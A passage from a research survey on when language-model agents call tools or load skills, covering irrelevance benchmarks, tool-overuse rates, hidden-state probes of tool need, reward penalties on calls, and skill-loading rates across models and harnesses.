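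However, BFCL is harder than purely random pairing. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that even top models made a wrong call on 19.8% of its irrelevance items on average, and open models on up to 37.5%. In some of these items, the tool partly matches the request. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), three fine-tuned models made 6, 11 and 17 errors on 240 irrelevance items. Every error involved a tool whose name or parameters overlapped with the request. For example, one model used a lawsuit search to look up traffic laws in Texas. These errors are consistent with structural alignment bias, but we can't tell how much the overlap contributed without knowing how many of the correctly rejected tools also overlapped.

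A better benchmark would include tools that match the task in subject and parameters but not in purpose, and would report results for these tools separately. It would also include the right tool in some cases, so that a model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

### Why skills may be different

The bias may carry over only partly to skills, because a skill has no typed parameters for the model to fill. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a name and a description, both in plain text. An agent sometimes loads a skill through a tool call, but it only has to supply the skill's name or number, which is equally easy for every skill on the list. Structural alignment, as Liu, Lin and colleagues define it, therefore can't explain why an agent loads one skill and not another.

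A skill's description could still mislead a model in a similar way. Suppose a user supplies blood test results and asks for a patient's MELD Na score, but the library has only a skill for the Child-Pugh score, another measure of liver disease. The two scores use some of the same tests, so a description that lists those tests would match much of the request. In the sandals experiment, models made fewer wrong calls when details moved from parameters into the description, but still more than in the basic set, which lacked those details. Nobody has yet tested skills this way, with descriptions that match the user's data but not the user's purpose.

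## Whether models can tell that no call is needed

On SRA-Bench, models loaded skills as often on tasks they could solve alone as on tasks they couldn't. Several teams have also found that models often call a calculator or a search tool for questions they can answer without it.

There are two main explanations for why models call tools they don't need. One is that models misjudge what they can do alone. The other is that a model's internal state contains accurate information about this, but the information doesn't control whether the model makes a call. Researchers can predict from a model's internal state whether it will need a tool, at least for arithmetic and similar tasks, but they haven't shown that the model makes that judgment and then ignores it. There is firmer evidence that training can make models call tools needlessly and can also teach them to stop.

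### Counting needless calls

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, proposed an early measure. Let $\alpha$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly without tools, and $\beta$ the share of those questions on which it calls a tool anyway when it has one. The tool overuse rate is

$$O=\alpha\cdot\beta$$

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the rate was 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.3% for Mistral-7B.

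This rate depends on both how many problems a model can solve alone and how often it calls a tool on those problems, so a weak model scores low however often it calls. Mistral-7B's rate was only 12.5% on the harder MATH problems, but it could solve just 17% of them alone. It called a tool on roughly 72% of the MATH problems it could already solve, compared with 60% on GSM8K. $\beta$ is more useful for comparing models.

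Qian and colleagues then trained models on solutions that explain at each step why a tool is or isn't needed. The GSM8K rates fell to 37.8% and 15.8%. On MATH, Llama's calls per problem fell from 1.93 to 0.88, but its overuse rate stayed at about 35%, because a problem with one needless call counts the same as a problem with five.

### Do models misjudge what they can do?

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tests this with a much finer measure of ability, the share of correct answers a model gives over 1,024 attempts at each math problem without tools. The models then attempted each problem eight times with a Python tool available. If a model's calls reflected its ability, it should call the tool less often on problems it usually gets right without it.

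The researchers found no consistent relationship between how often a model solved a problem and how many tool calls it made. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time, and often made none on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. The researchers conclude that models misjudge their own knowledge, which they call a "knowledge epistemic illusion".

But we can't tell from call counts how a model judges its own ability. A model would produce the same counts if it judged its ability accurately but that judgment didn't affect its calls, or if it had simply learned to do math in Python.

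The researchers also tried to correct the supposed illusion through preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse response to the same prompt. The better response reached the answer with at most one tool call, and the worse one used many. Calls fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and 82.8% for ReTool-32B, a model trained for heavy tool use, while average accuracy rose slightly, so many of the calls had evidently been unnecessary. However, because the training pairs favor fewer calls, a model could learn to call less without getting better at judging its own ability.

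### Reading need from a model's internal state

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the models' internals in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. Their benchmark, When2Tool, always offers a suitable tool but varies how much the model needs it. An easy task might ask for the capital of France or the output of `print(2+3)`. A hard one might ask the model to multiply two twelve-digit numbers, date an invented treaty or trace a long program.

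With no guidance on when to use tools, six Qwen3 and Llama models each made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 tasks. Many of these calls were justified, since the models on average fail more than half of the benchmark's tasks without tools. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, but even these aren't clearly excessive, because it can solve only about 37% of easy tasks without tools. Llama-3.3-70B is a clearer case of overuse, since it made 1,482 calls on the easy tasks but can solve about three-quarters of such tasks without tools.

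Prompting did not stop models from making unneeded calls. Telling them to use tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones, and average accuracy fell by 8.4 points. Asking them to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting helped the Qwen models somewhat. Given the same prompt, the Llama models described the calls they would make but almost never wrote a valid one, which looks more like a formatting failure than poor judgment.

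The researchers next trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden state, the numbers that represent the text inside the model. They ran each model without tools and labeled the tasks it failed as needing one. For each task, they recorded the hidden state $h$ after the model had read the request but before it had written anything. The probe then estimates

$$P(\text{tool needed})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

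The weights $w$ and constant $b$ come from training on 900 tasks, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

On the 2,250 test tasks, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC here is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that the model failed without tools than to a randomly chosen task that it solved without them. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

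### Steering the model with the probe

Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If the estimated need for a tool was below a threshold, the reply began "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it began "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then wrote the rest. The table compares this method with the prompt saying that tools are expensive, using results averaged over the six models.

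| Change from the neutral prompt | Calls per easy task | Calls per hard task | Accuracy, easy tasks | Accuracy, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use tools sparingly | −0.55 | −0.35 | −6.3 points | −11.1 points |
| Probe, with a threshold of 0.5 | −0.66 | −0.24 | −1.1 points | −0.8 points |

Overall, the probe cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. Qwen3-4B went from 2,118 calls to 1,309 while its accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.5%, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 9.8 points.

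Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points while making about a third fewer calls, but the probe's judgment probably contributed little to either change. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 switches many tasks from the sentence that favors a tool to the one that favors answering directly. The model's calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804, so the sentence's content had little effect on how often it called tools. The improvement may have come from having an opening sentence at all, regardless of its content.

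On Qwen3-4B, a simpler method came fairly close to the probe's accuracy. The researchers asked the model whether it could solve each task without tools, and used the probability it gave to "No" in place of the probe's score. At about 0.76 calls per task, this method reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the probe. The probability of "No" therefore contains some of the same information as the probe's score.

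The signal was weaker on ordinary factual questions that required a search tool. Probes trained separately on six question sets had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.84. Steering reduced searches by up to 56% without lowering accuracy, but some of that reduction may not require a probe. On the HotpotQA questions, steering cut searches from 802 to 404. A prompt that made tool use mandatory cut them to 367 and was no less accurate than the neutral prompt, though accuracy was 2.8 points higher with steering.

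### Defining need by reliability

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define need separately for each model. Many earlier studies had people or another model decide which questions required a tool. Sun and colleagues' labels were already specific to each model, but they used a single run. The new definition requires ten correct answers in a row:

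$$n_f(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if model } f \text{ answers } x \text{ correctly in all 10 runs without tools}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The criterion for not needing a tool is strict. With ten runs, a question that a model gets right 93% of the time has about an even chance of counting as one that needs a tool. With 15 runs, the average share of arithmetic problems that count as needing a tool rises from 32.0% to 34.7%.

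The researchers gave four small models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The models' decisions about whether to call a tool did not match their measured need for it on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

Many of these errors were missed calls. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made a needless call on 38.2% of problems and missed a needed one on only 3.5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 15.0% and 39.0%. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B missed more needed calls than it made needless ones. A general eagerness to use tools can't explain this mix of errors, although the strict definition adds to the number of missed calls.

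The probe results also depended on the subject. Cheng and colleagues could predict fairly well when a model needed a tool for arithmetic, but on TruthfulQA the signal was weaker and appeared in fewer parts of the model. They suggest that the size and number of terms in an arithmetic problem show how hard it is, while a factual question gives few such clues. Together with the search results above, this means the evidence that models "already know" when they need tools is good for tasks that look hard when they are hard, but much weaker for other tasks.

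They then used the probe to force a call when it predicted that one was needed and to block the call otherwise. The middle column below, calculated from their published counts, shows for comparison how often a model would go wrong if it never called a tool.

| Model and task | Errors when the model decides | Errors if it never calls | Errors with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14% | 9.4% |
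| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 26% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 41% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 28% | 15.9% |

The probe beats both alternatives in every row. But for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, simply removing the calculator would have achieved most of the improvement. The Llama results are better evidence that the probe can identify which problems need a tool.

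### Why a readable signal doesn't prove that the model knows

A probe can find information in a model's hidden state that the model never uses to assess itself. For example, a model that reads two twelve-digit numbers has to represent their digits somehow, and a probe can learn from that representation that long numbers usually lead to wrong answers.

Sun and colleagues partly tested this by training another probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 calls per task, steering with this probe gave 82.2% accuracy, against 84.8% with the probe trained on the model's failures. Training on failures seems to help a little, but they acknowledge that the probe trained this way may still rely on surface signs of difficulty.

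Cheng and colleagues treat the probe's output as the model's belief about whether it needs a call. They find that most wrong decisions occur where this "belief" is correct, and call this a "knowing-doing gap". The method partly builds in that result because they trained the probe on the correct labels. It should therefore be right more often than the model's own decisions, which were not trained on those labels. The probe's success shows that the information was available, but not that the model had formed a belief and failed to act on it.

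They also trained a probe to predict whether the model would make a call. In the last layers, just before the model writes its first word, the weights of this probe and the one for need point in nearly unrelated directions. This fits the idea that need has little influence on the decision, but one would expect the probes to differ anyway, because the models' behavior had already shown that need and calling were poorly matched. Information about need could also affect the decision in earlier layers, where the two directions were sometimes more alike.

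Changing the hidden state is a better test than reading it. When the researchers shifted it along the direction that predicts calls, they corrected at least 94% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic and 66% to 99% on TruthfulQA, so that direction affects what the model does. They didn't run a comparable test on the direction that predicts need, and they describe the evidence for it as correlational. The evidence would be more convincing if shifting the state along that direction changed the model's statements about its ability but not its calls.

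The probe is just as useful despite this, because a developer who can read the hidden state can use the prediction whether or not the model "knows" anything.

### How training teaches needless calls

Training data is one likely cause. Ross and colleagues note that most public datasets contain many examples where the prompt lists tools and the model calls one, but far fewer where the model calls none. A model can do well on such data by learning to make a call whenever tools are listed, but that rule fails when none of the tools fits or the model doesn't need one.

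Reinforcement learning can add to the problem. In this kind of training, a model tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Developers often reward only a correct final answer, so calls carry no penalty. Even a tiny expected gain then justifies a call, and training does not discourage calls that bring no gain.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tracked this during training. As Qwen2.5-7B learned from rewards for correct answers, its calls per competition problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Some of the extra calls may have helped, so the researchers also trained models with a small charge for each call. For an answer reached after $n$ calls, the reward was

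$$r=\begin{cases}1-0.05\,n & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The limit was 16 calls, and even a correct answer that used all 16 earned 0.2, far more than a wrong one. By this formula, a first call is worth making if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least about 2.5 percentage points. The table gives accuracy, with calls per problem in brackets. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students.

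| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct answers only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, with a charge for calls | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, correct answers only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, with a charge for calls | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

This is the strongest evidence for any of the proposed causes, because changing the reward changed the behavior. The 7B model made about a third as many calls with nearly the same average accuracy. But all the experiments used math problems and a Python tool, and skipping a search or a database lookup may reduce accuracy more than skipping a Python call.

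*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty on tool calls early in training may stop a model from exploring tools at all. The model would then learn to avoid tools before learning when they help.

### Teaching restraint without teaching refusal

Adding training examples in which the model answers without calling a tool has had mixed results. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned three models to answer directly on tasks they could solve alone and to call tools on tasks they couldn't. Accuracy rose by two to three points, but only the smallest model made noticeably fewer calls. Increasing the data for Qwen3-4B from 900 examples to 6,000 didn't reduce its calls either.

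Ross and colleagues' training had the opposite effect, making models too reluctant to call tools. Their benchmark, When2Call, gives a model four possible responses: answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or say that it can't answer. They started with questions that already had a suitable tool. They kept each original question and usually made a second version by removing a detail the tool requires, so that the model should ask for it. A third version was a related question that the tool can't answer. In one example, a user asks for a student's grades when the only tool retrieves the student's records.

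Every question in When2Call requires a tool or outside information, so a direct answer is always a fabrication. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model recognizes that it can't make a useful call, not whether it could answer without one. When2Call scores a model by which of four written responses it assigns the highest probability.

They trained two small models in two ways. Fine-tuning used only correct responses, while preference training paired each correct response with a wrong one. The last column shows how often each model wrote the right call on BFCL tasks that require one.

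| Model | Training | When2Call accuracy | Correct calls on BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary tool-use data | 47.8% | 57.9% |
| 4B | Fine-tuning on When2Call | 67.8% | 51.7% |
| 4B | Preference training on When2Call | 69.1% | 54.0% |
| 8B | Ordinary tool-use data | 49.1% | 62.2% |
| 8B | Fine-tuning on When2Call | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 8B | Preference training on When2Call | 70.0% | 62.5% |

Fine-tuning taught the models to refrain from unnecessary calls, but it also lowered their scores by about five or six points on tasks that required a call. Randomly pairing tools with unrelated requests, an easier way to produce examples where no call is needed, led to a similar drop. Preference training avoided the drop for the 8B model and reduced it for the 4B model, and it improved both models' scores on BFCL's irrelevance items.

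The preference method may not be the only reason for the better results, because its training data also differed. Half of that data consisted of pairs with a correct call as the right response and a faulty call as the wrong one, added specifically to protect the models' ability to use tools.

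## How the behaviour differs between model families, sizes and agent software

Models from different developers differ in how often they load skills, as we would expect if training can make a model call tools too often or too rarely. The eight models on SRA-Bench had the same tasks and the same lists of skills, but their loading rates ranged from 11% to 72%. Size is a weak predictor of a model's loading rate. A model may also load skills often for one kind of task and almost never for another, and some models load skills twice as often in one harness as in another.

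### Loading rates by model and task

Su and colleagues measured how often each model loaded at least one skill from its list of 50:

| Model | MedCalc-Bench | TheoremQA | BigCodeBench | LogicBench | CHAMP | ToolQA | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.4% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 55.0% | 13.5% | 2.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.3% | 24.9% | 7.2% | 45.9% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.4% | 77.2% | 88.2% | 87.5% | 15.7% | 1.5% | 54.1% |
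| Llama-8B | 97.8% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 99.7% | 86.5% | 2.9% | 72.1% |
| Llama-70B | 0.9% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 32.6% | 1.8% | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| Mistral-24B | 32.1% | 45.1% | 6.4% | 38.0% | 22.9% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 86.5% | 55.3% | 27.5% | 25.7% | 25.6% | 7.8% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 6.8% | 19.5% | 0.4% | 15.7% | 38.7% | 31.2% |

In the Qwen3 family, the overall rate is about the same at 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, then more than doubles at 235 billion. In the Llama family, the larger model loads far less than the smaller one. (The two Llama models come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3, so they differ in more than size.)

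The type of task matters about as much as the model. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of the eight models on LogicBench and the highest on ToolQA, where six of the others were below 8%. A model's overall rate therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks, and ToolQA makes up more than a quarter of SRA-Bench. If all six datasets counted equally, Llama-8B's rate would rise from 72% to 80% and GPT-5.4's would fall from 31% to 26%.

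### Why loading more isn't judging better

Mistral-24B and GPT-5.4 have similar overall rates, although Mistral-24B loaded something nearly five times as often when the search had found no gold skill. The overall rate hides this because it is a weighted average:

$$r = c\,h + (1-c)\,f$$

Here $h$ is the loading rate when a gold skill is on the list, $f$ is the rate when none is, and $c$ is the share of tasks with a gold skill on the list. On SRA-Bench $c$ is 84%, so $f$ has little effect on the overall rate. If GPT-5.4 had loaded skills as often as Mistral-24B when no gold skill was listed, its overall rate would have risen by only about two percentage points.

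A model with good judgment would also load skills more often where they help more. Llama-70B loaded a skill on only 0.9% of the medical tasks, although the gold skill raised its accuracy there by 26 points, more than on any other dataset. Qwen3-235B loaded skills on 77% of TheoremQA tasks, where the gold skill raised its accuracy by four points, but on only 1.5% of ToolQA tasks, where the gain was 16 points.

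Llama-8B loaded a skill on nearly every medical task, where the gold skill could add 35 points to its score. It loaded skills almost as often on the Python tasks in BigCodeBench, where the possible gain was three points. Loading skills so often gave it the chance to benefit from the medical ones, but doesn't show that it could tell where skills would help.

### Relevance or type of task?

The mix of tasks can't fully explain why GPT-5.4 loaded fewer skills when the search found no gold skill, but it might explain the behavior of other models. If most of the searches that found no gold skill involved logic questions, a model that rarely loads skills for logic questions would seem sensitive to relevance.

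How often a search finds the right skill varies by benchmark. BM25 put the gold skill in its first ten results for 80.7% of TheoremQA tasks but only 36.1% of LogicBench tasks. Rewriting the text that BM25 searches doesn't remove the difference. *Skills Know Their Neighbors* (2026) reports that, with rewritten text, recall at 10 was 83.7% on TheoremQA, 45.3% on LogicBench and 39.1% on CHAMP.

The published scores allow a rough test of how much the mix of tasks could explain, though this is an inference from the scores and not a result that Su and colleagues report. Their rerankers only reorder BM25's 50 candidates, so any gold skill in a reranker's first ten must have been among the 50. The best reranker placed 56.4% of LogicBench's gold skills in its first ten, so at most 331 of the 760 logic tasks had no gold skill among the 50. The same calculation gives upper limits of about 330 tasks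 for ToolQA, 228 for BigCodeBench, 111 for CHAMP, and 82 each for TheoremQA and MedCalc-Bench.

Now suppose that a model ignores relevance and always loads at its usual rate for each dataset, $r_d$. The lowest rate it could then show on the 880 tasks without a gold skill is

$$f_{\min}=\min_{n_d}\frac{1}{880}\sum_d n_d\,r_d,\qquad \sum_d n_d=880,\quad 0\le n_d\le L_d$$

where $n_d$ is the number of these tasks from dataset $d$ and $L_d$ is the limit for that dataset. For GPT-5.4, the lowest total comes from filling the limits for LogicBench, TheoremQA, CHAMP and BigCodeBench and taking the remaining 130 or so tasks from ToolQA. That gives 118 loads, or 13.4%.

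| Model | Lowest rate the task mix could produce | Measured rate without a gold skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 3.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 19% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 14.3% |
| Llama-8B | 60% | 64.1% |
| Llama-70B | 8% | 14.5% |

The first four models loaded skills less often when the gold skill was missing, and the drop was larger than the task mix could explain. They were therefore probably responding to the candidates themselves. This includes Mistral-24B, whose gap was 13 points. For the other four models, the task mix could account for the whole gap. It could also explain why Llama-70B loaded slightly more often when the gold skill was missing, because its searches often failed on LogicBench, where it also loaded most.

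The calculation covers only differences between datasets. Within BigCodeBench, for instance, a model may also be less inclined to use any skill on tasks for which a suitable one is hard to find.

### Unsuitable, unneeded and nonexistent tools

Besides making unsuitable and unneeded calls, models can call tools that don't exist. A model that avoids one of these errors can still make the others.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports average error rates of 19.8% for top models and 37.5% for open ones on BFCL's irrelevance items, which test for unsuitable tool calls. The paper's top models include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both well behind the current best. These error rates can't be compared with GPT-5.4's 3.6% on SRA-Bench, where the model chose from 50 skills and could often answer the question without one.

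The number of unneeded calls varies widely even among top models. The same researchers counted the calls each model made, when a tool was available, on GSM8K problems it could solve at least half the time without tools. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per problem, Gemini 3 Pro 0.86 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.98. Size had no consistent effect either. The average fell from 0.56 for Qwen3-8B to 0.37 for Qwen3-32B, but in the older Qwen2.5 family it rose from 1.03 at 7 billion parameters to 1.47 at 32 billion.

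A model can also call a tool by an invented name that is not on its list. Akash and Gupta looked for such calls in BFCL's longer conversations (*Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent...*). Five versions of Anthropic's 4.x models made none in 2,599 calls, which puts the true rate below about 0.12% with 95% confidence. Among six sizes of Qwen3, the rate was zero at 0.6 billion parameters, rose to 1.87% at 14 billion, and was zero again at 32 billion.

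The rise and fall across Qwen3 sizes is based on very few errors. Akash and Gupta count 14 invented calls among 973 from the Qwen3 models. If the 32-billion model made around 200 calls and invented none, its true rate could still be above 1%. The Anthropic result is much firmer, but it covers only invented calls. Claude Opus 4.7, also a 4.x model, readily loaded unneeded skills in the test by Han and colleagues.

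Invented names are also the easiest of these errors to fix, because the harness can check each name against its list of tools before running the call. When Akash and Gupta added this check and had the harness return a tool-not-found message, the invented calls disappeared. On Qwen3-8B, the message worked just as well when it didn't list the available tools. A harness has no comparable check for an unsuitable tool, because the name is valid and the call may run without an error.

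### The same models in two harnesses

SRA-Bench uses a single harness, so it can't separate a model's habits from the effects of the software around it. Han and colleagues ran eight models on 177 tasks in both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their overall score for a run is

$$\text{SU}=g\,(0.7\,C+0.3\,B)$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the agent opened the relevant skill and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the weighted share of the skill's required steps that the agent carried out, and $B$ is the weighted share of its prohibitions that the agent respected. The table shows Claude Code first and Codex second. "Steps followed" covers only the runs that opened the skill.

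| Model | Opened the skill | Steps followed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% → 97% | 63% → 49% | 0.613 → 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% → 84% | 61% → 63% | 0.599 → 0.535 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% → 88% | 64% → 63% | 0.597 → 0.559 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83% → 86% | 59% → 50% | 0.501 → 0.446 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 45% → 68% | 59% → 30% | 0.318 → 0.238 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% → 71% | 64% → 60% | 0.267 → 0.421 |
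| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% → 65% | 59% → 57% | 0.250 → 0.379 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34% → 71% | 58% → 53% | 0.190 → 0.374 |

GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 each opened the skill about twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code. Testing them only in Claude Code would have suggested that they usually overlook skills.

Not every change in the overall score comes from loading. GPT-5.5 fell from first place to third because it followed fewer of the steps, while its loading rate hardly moved. Qwen3.6-Max opened more skills in Codex but followed them so poorly that it dropped from fifth place to last. (A separate table in the paper gives lower Claude Code scores for Qwen3.6-Max, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the exact order in the lower half is uncertain.)

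One likely reason for the difference in loading is that agents load skills differently in each harness. In Claude Code, the agent calls a dedicated Skill tool. In Codex, the prompt lists a file path for each skill, and the agent opens the file. Coding models have a lot of practice opening files, but models from developers other than Anthropic may have had little practice with Claude Code's Skill tool. The harnesses also differ in their prompts and other tools, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

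Han and colleagues isolated one feature within Codex by comparing progressive disclosure with putting the whole skill in the initial instructions. Models took up skills more often when the whole skill was in the initial instructions. The increase came mostly from models that had often missed the skill, and it was largest for skills with uninformative names such as "tdd". When a model took up a skill in both arrangements, it followed the skill about equally well in each.

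The researchers conclude that skill use is "a capability conditioned on the harness" rather than a fixed property of the model. This is largely right for loading rates, but the model also matters a good deal. GPT-5.5, the two Claude models and MiniMax-M3 opened skills most often in both harnesses, and even in Codex the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was more than 30 points. A claim such as "GLM-5.1 under-loads" is meaningful only for a specified harness.

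Han and colleagues tested over-invocation, the loading of unneeded skills, only in Claude Code. GLM-5.1 rarely loaded skills of any kind there, but this may not hold in Codex.

### When the interface sets the rate

In some tests, a model may have a low loading rate because its commands fail, not because it decides against loading skills. Han and colleagues left out Google's Gemini models because the software that passed on their requests renamed or dropped parts of the Skill tool, so the models couldn't use it. Had they been included, they would have appeared never to load a skill. *SkillGate* (2026), a project on training agents to select skills, warns that a harness with its own call format can reject valid calls from models that weren't trained on that format. It therefore let each outside model use its developer's standard format.

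This may explain why Llama-3.1-8B behaved so differently in two tests that use Python problems. On SRA-Bench, it loaded more skills than any other model, and it loaded one on 96% of the Python tasks. In *Skill Following* (2026), it never invoked a retrieved skill, while DeepSeek-V3.2 invoked one in at least 97.5% of cases. The two tests differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the results make it hard to conclude that Llama-3.1-8B has a general tendency to load skills.

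The length of the skill list can change the loading rate just as much. In *SkillBrowser*, Qwen3.6-Plus loaded the gold skill on 71.2% of TheoremQA tasks when given four descriptions and on 7.1% when given 512. This gap, for one model on one set of tasks, is wider than the gap between the highest and lowest overall rates on SRA-Bench.

### Tests of newer models

These results predate the strongest current models. The newest models in the harness comparison are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the SRA-Bench results are older. Model size and family predict little about loading rates, so the rates reported here may not hold for these models' successors.

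*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing two later models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model would run in Claude Code, Codex and two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, for a total of 20,400 trials. This design can show whether a difference comes from the model, the harness or a particular pairing. However, two of the pairings need an outside service to translate between the companies' formats, which could affect the results.

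One part of the plan tests over-invocation by varying how strongly the instructions encourage skill use, across four levels, and removing the relevant skill in half of the trials. This would show whether a prompt that encourages loading, like SRA-Bench's, leads agents to load skills that don't fit.

The researchers also repeat each trial with identical inputs, since an agent may load a skill on one run and ignore it on the next. Before the main experiment, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code must load the right skill in all 60 trials for each type of task. An agent with a true loading rate of 95% would pass that test less than 5% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the skill clearly matches the task. The experimental conditions have only ten trials for each task and pairing. An agent that loads the skill in eight of those ten could have a true rate from about 44% to 97%, so the design is better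 at detecting large effects than small ones.

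## Whether retrieved tools and skills improve results

How often an agent loads skills doesn't show whether they improve its work. Skills that experts pick for a task usually improve results, but those an agent finds in a large library help much less. On tasks the model can already do, the skills it finds often add only overhead. Skills help most clearly when they contain information the model lacks.

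Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested something close to the best case, in which experts had chosen the skills for each job. Across 87 jobs and 18 combinations of model and harness, adding these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The choice of jobs favors skills, though, because the reviewers rejected jobs on which the skills made no measurable difference. *SkillBuffBench* points out that nearly all the evidence that skills help comes from hand-picked skills like these.

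### From hand-picked skills to whatever the search finds

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, removed these advantages one at a time. They ran each of 84 SkillsBench tasks three times per setting, with each model in a harness suited to it.

In the setting with the most help, the agent was given skills chosen by experts ("curated" skills) and told to load them all. In the second, it had the same skills but chose which to load. In the last two, it had to search a library of 34,198 public skills, first with the curated skills added and then without them. The table shows pass rates, with loading rates in brackets where the agent had a choice.

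| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, agent must load all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, agent chooses | 51.2% (62%) | 38.9% (86%) | 31.6% (74%) |
| Search, curated skills in the library | 40.1% (44%) | 33.5% (70%) | 26.7% (66%) |
| Search, curated skills removed | 38.4% (16%) | 19.8% (38%) | 19.7% (55%) |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

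The researchers also tested a condition between the second and third rows, in which they added distractors to the curated skills to make a list of five. Claude's pass rate fell to 43.5%, and the share of its runs that loaded every curated skill fell from 49% to 31%. Qwen's pass rate was 33.7%, slightly higher than without the distractors.

Claude gained 20 points from skills when it had to load them and only 3.0 when it could find nothing but general-purpose ones. About 12 of the 17 lost points disappeared before any searching began, while all the curated skills were still on a short list. Kimi lost nothing at that stage. Most of its loss, nearly 14 points, came when the researchers removed the curated skills from the library. So Claude's results fit the view that agents overlook skills they need, while Kimi's suggest that the main problem is a library with nothing suitable in it. (The order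 of the steps affects this split. Once Claude ignores many of the curated skills, removing them can't cost it much.)

Claude searched fairly well when it wrote its own queries, looked at the results and tried again. This put 65.5% of the curated skills in its first five results, compared with 47.0% for a single embedding search.

Kimi and Qwen both did slightly worse with general-purpose skills than with none. Liu, Ji and colleagues suggest that irrelevant skills misled them. That may have happened in some runs, but the differences are small enough that they could easily be chance. Each setting has only 252 runs, so Kimi's deficit is about five runs, Qwen's is about two, and Claude's 3.0-point gain with the skills is about eight. The results show that general-purpose skills did little for any of the three models, but they don't show that the skills did harm.

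Researchers disagree about how realistic the curated skills are. Liu, Ji and colleagues describe a task that requires finding flood days at river and coastal measuring stations. Its three curated skills supply the interface for downloading water levels, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days, which together come close to a full solution. SkillsBench, however, screened out skills that contained task-specific answers. Both descriptions can be true, because a skill can contain no answers and still fit one task so closely that a user could never expect to find an equivalent in a public library.

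### Rewriting retrieved skills for the task

Liu, Ji and colleagues also tried to make retrieved skills more useful by having the agent rewrite them. The agent reads the job and the retrieved skills, attempts the job, and judges its attempt without seeing the official checker. It then writes a new set of skills for that job and starts again.

In one example, the agent had to split a neural network's computation across several processors. One retrieved skill explained how to divide the network's weights, and another covered custom gradient functions. The agent loaded only the first, and its code failed when it ran on more than one processor. After the agent merged the two skills into one, its code passed every test.

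| Jobs and library | Model | No skills | Retrieved skills | Rewritten skills |
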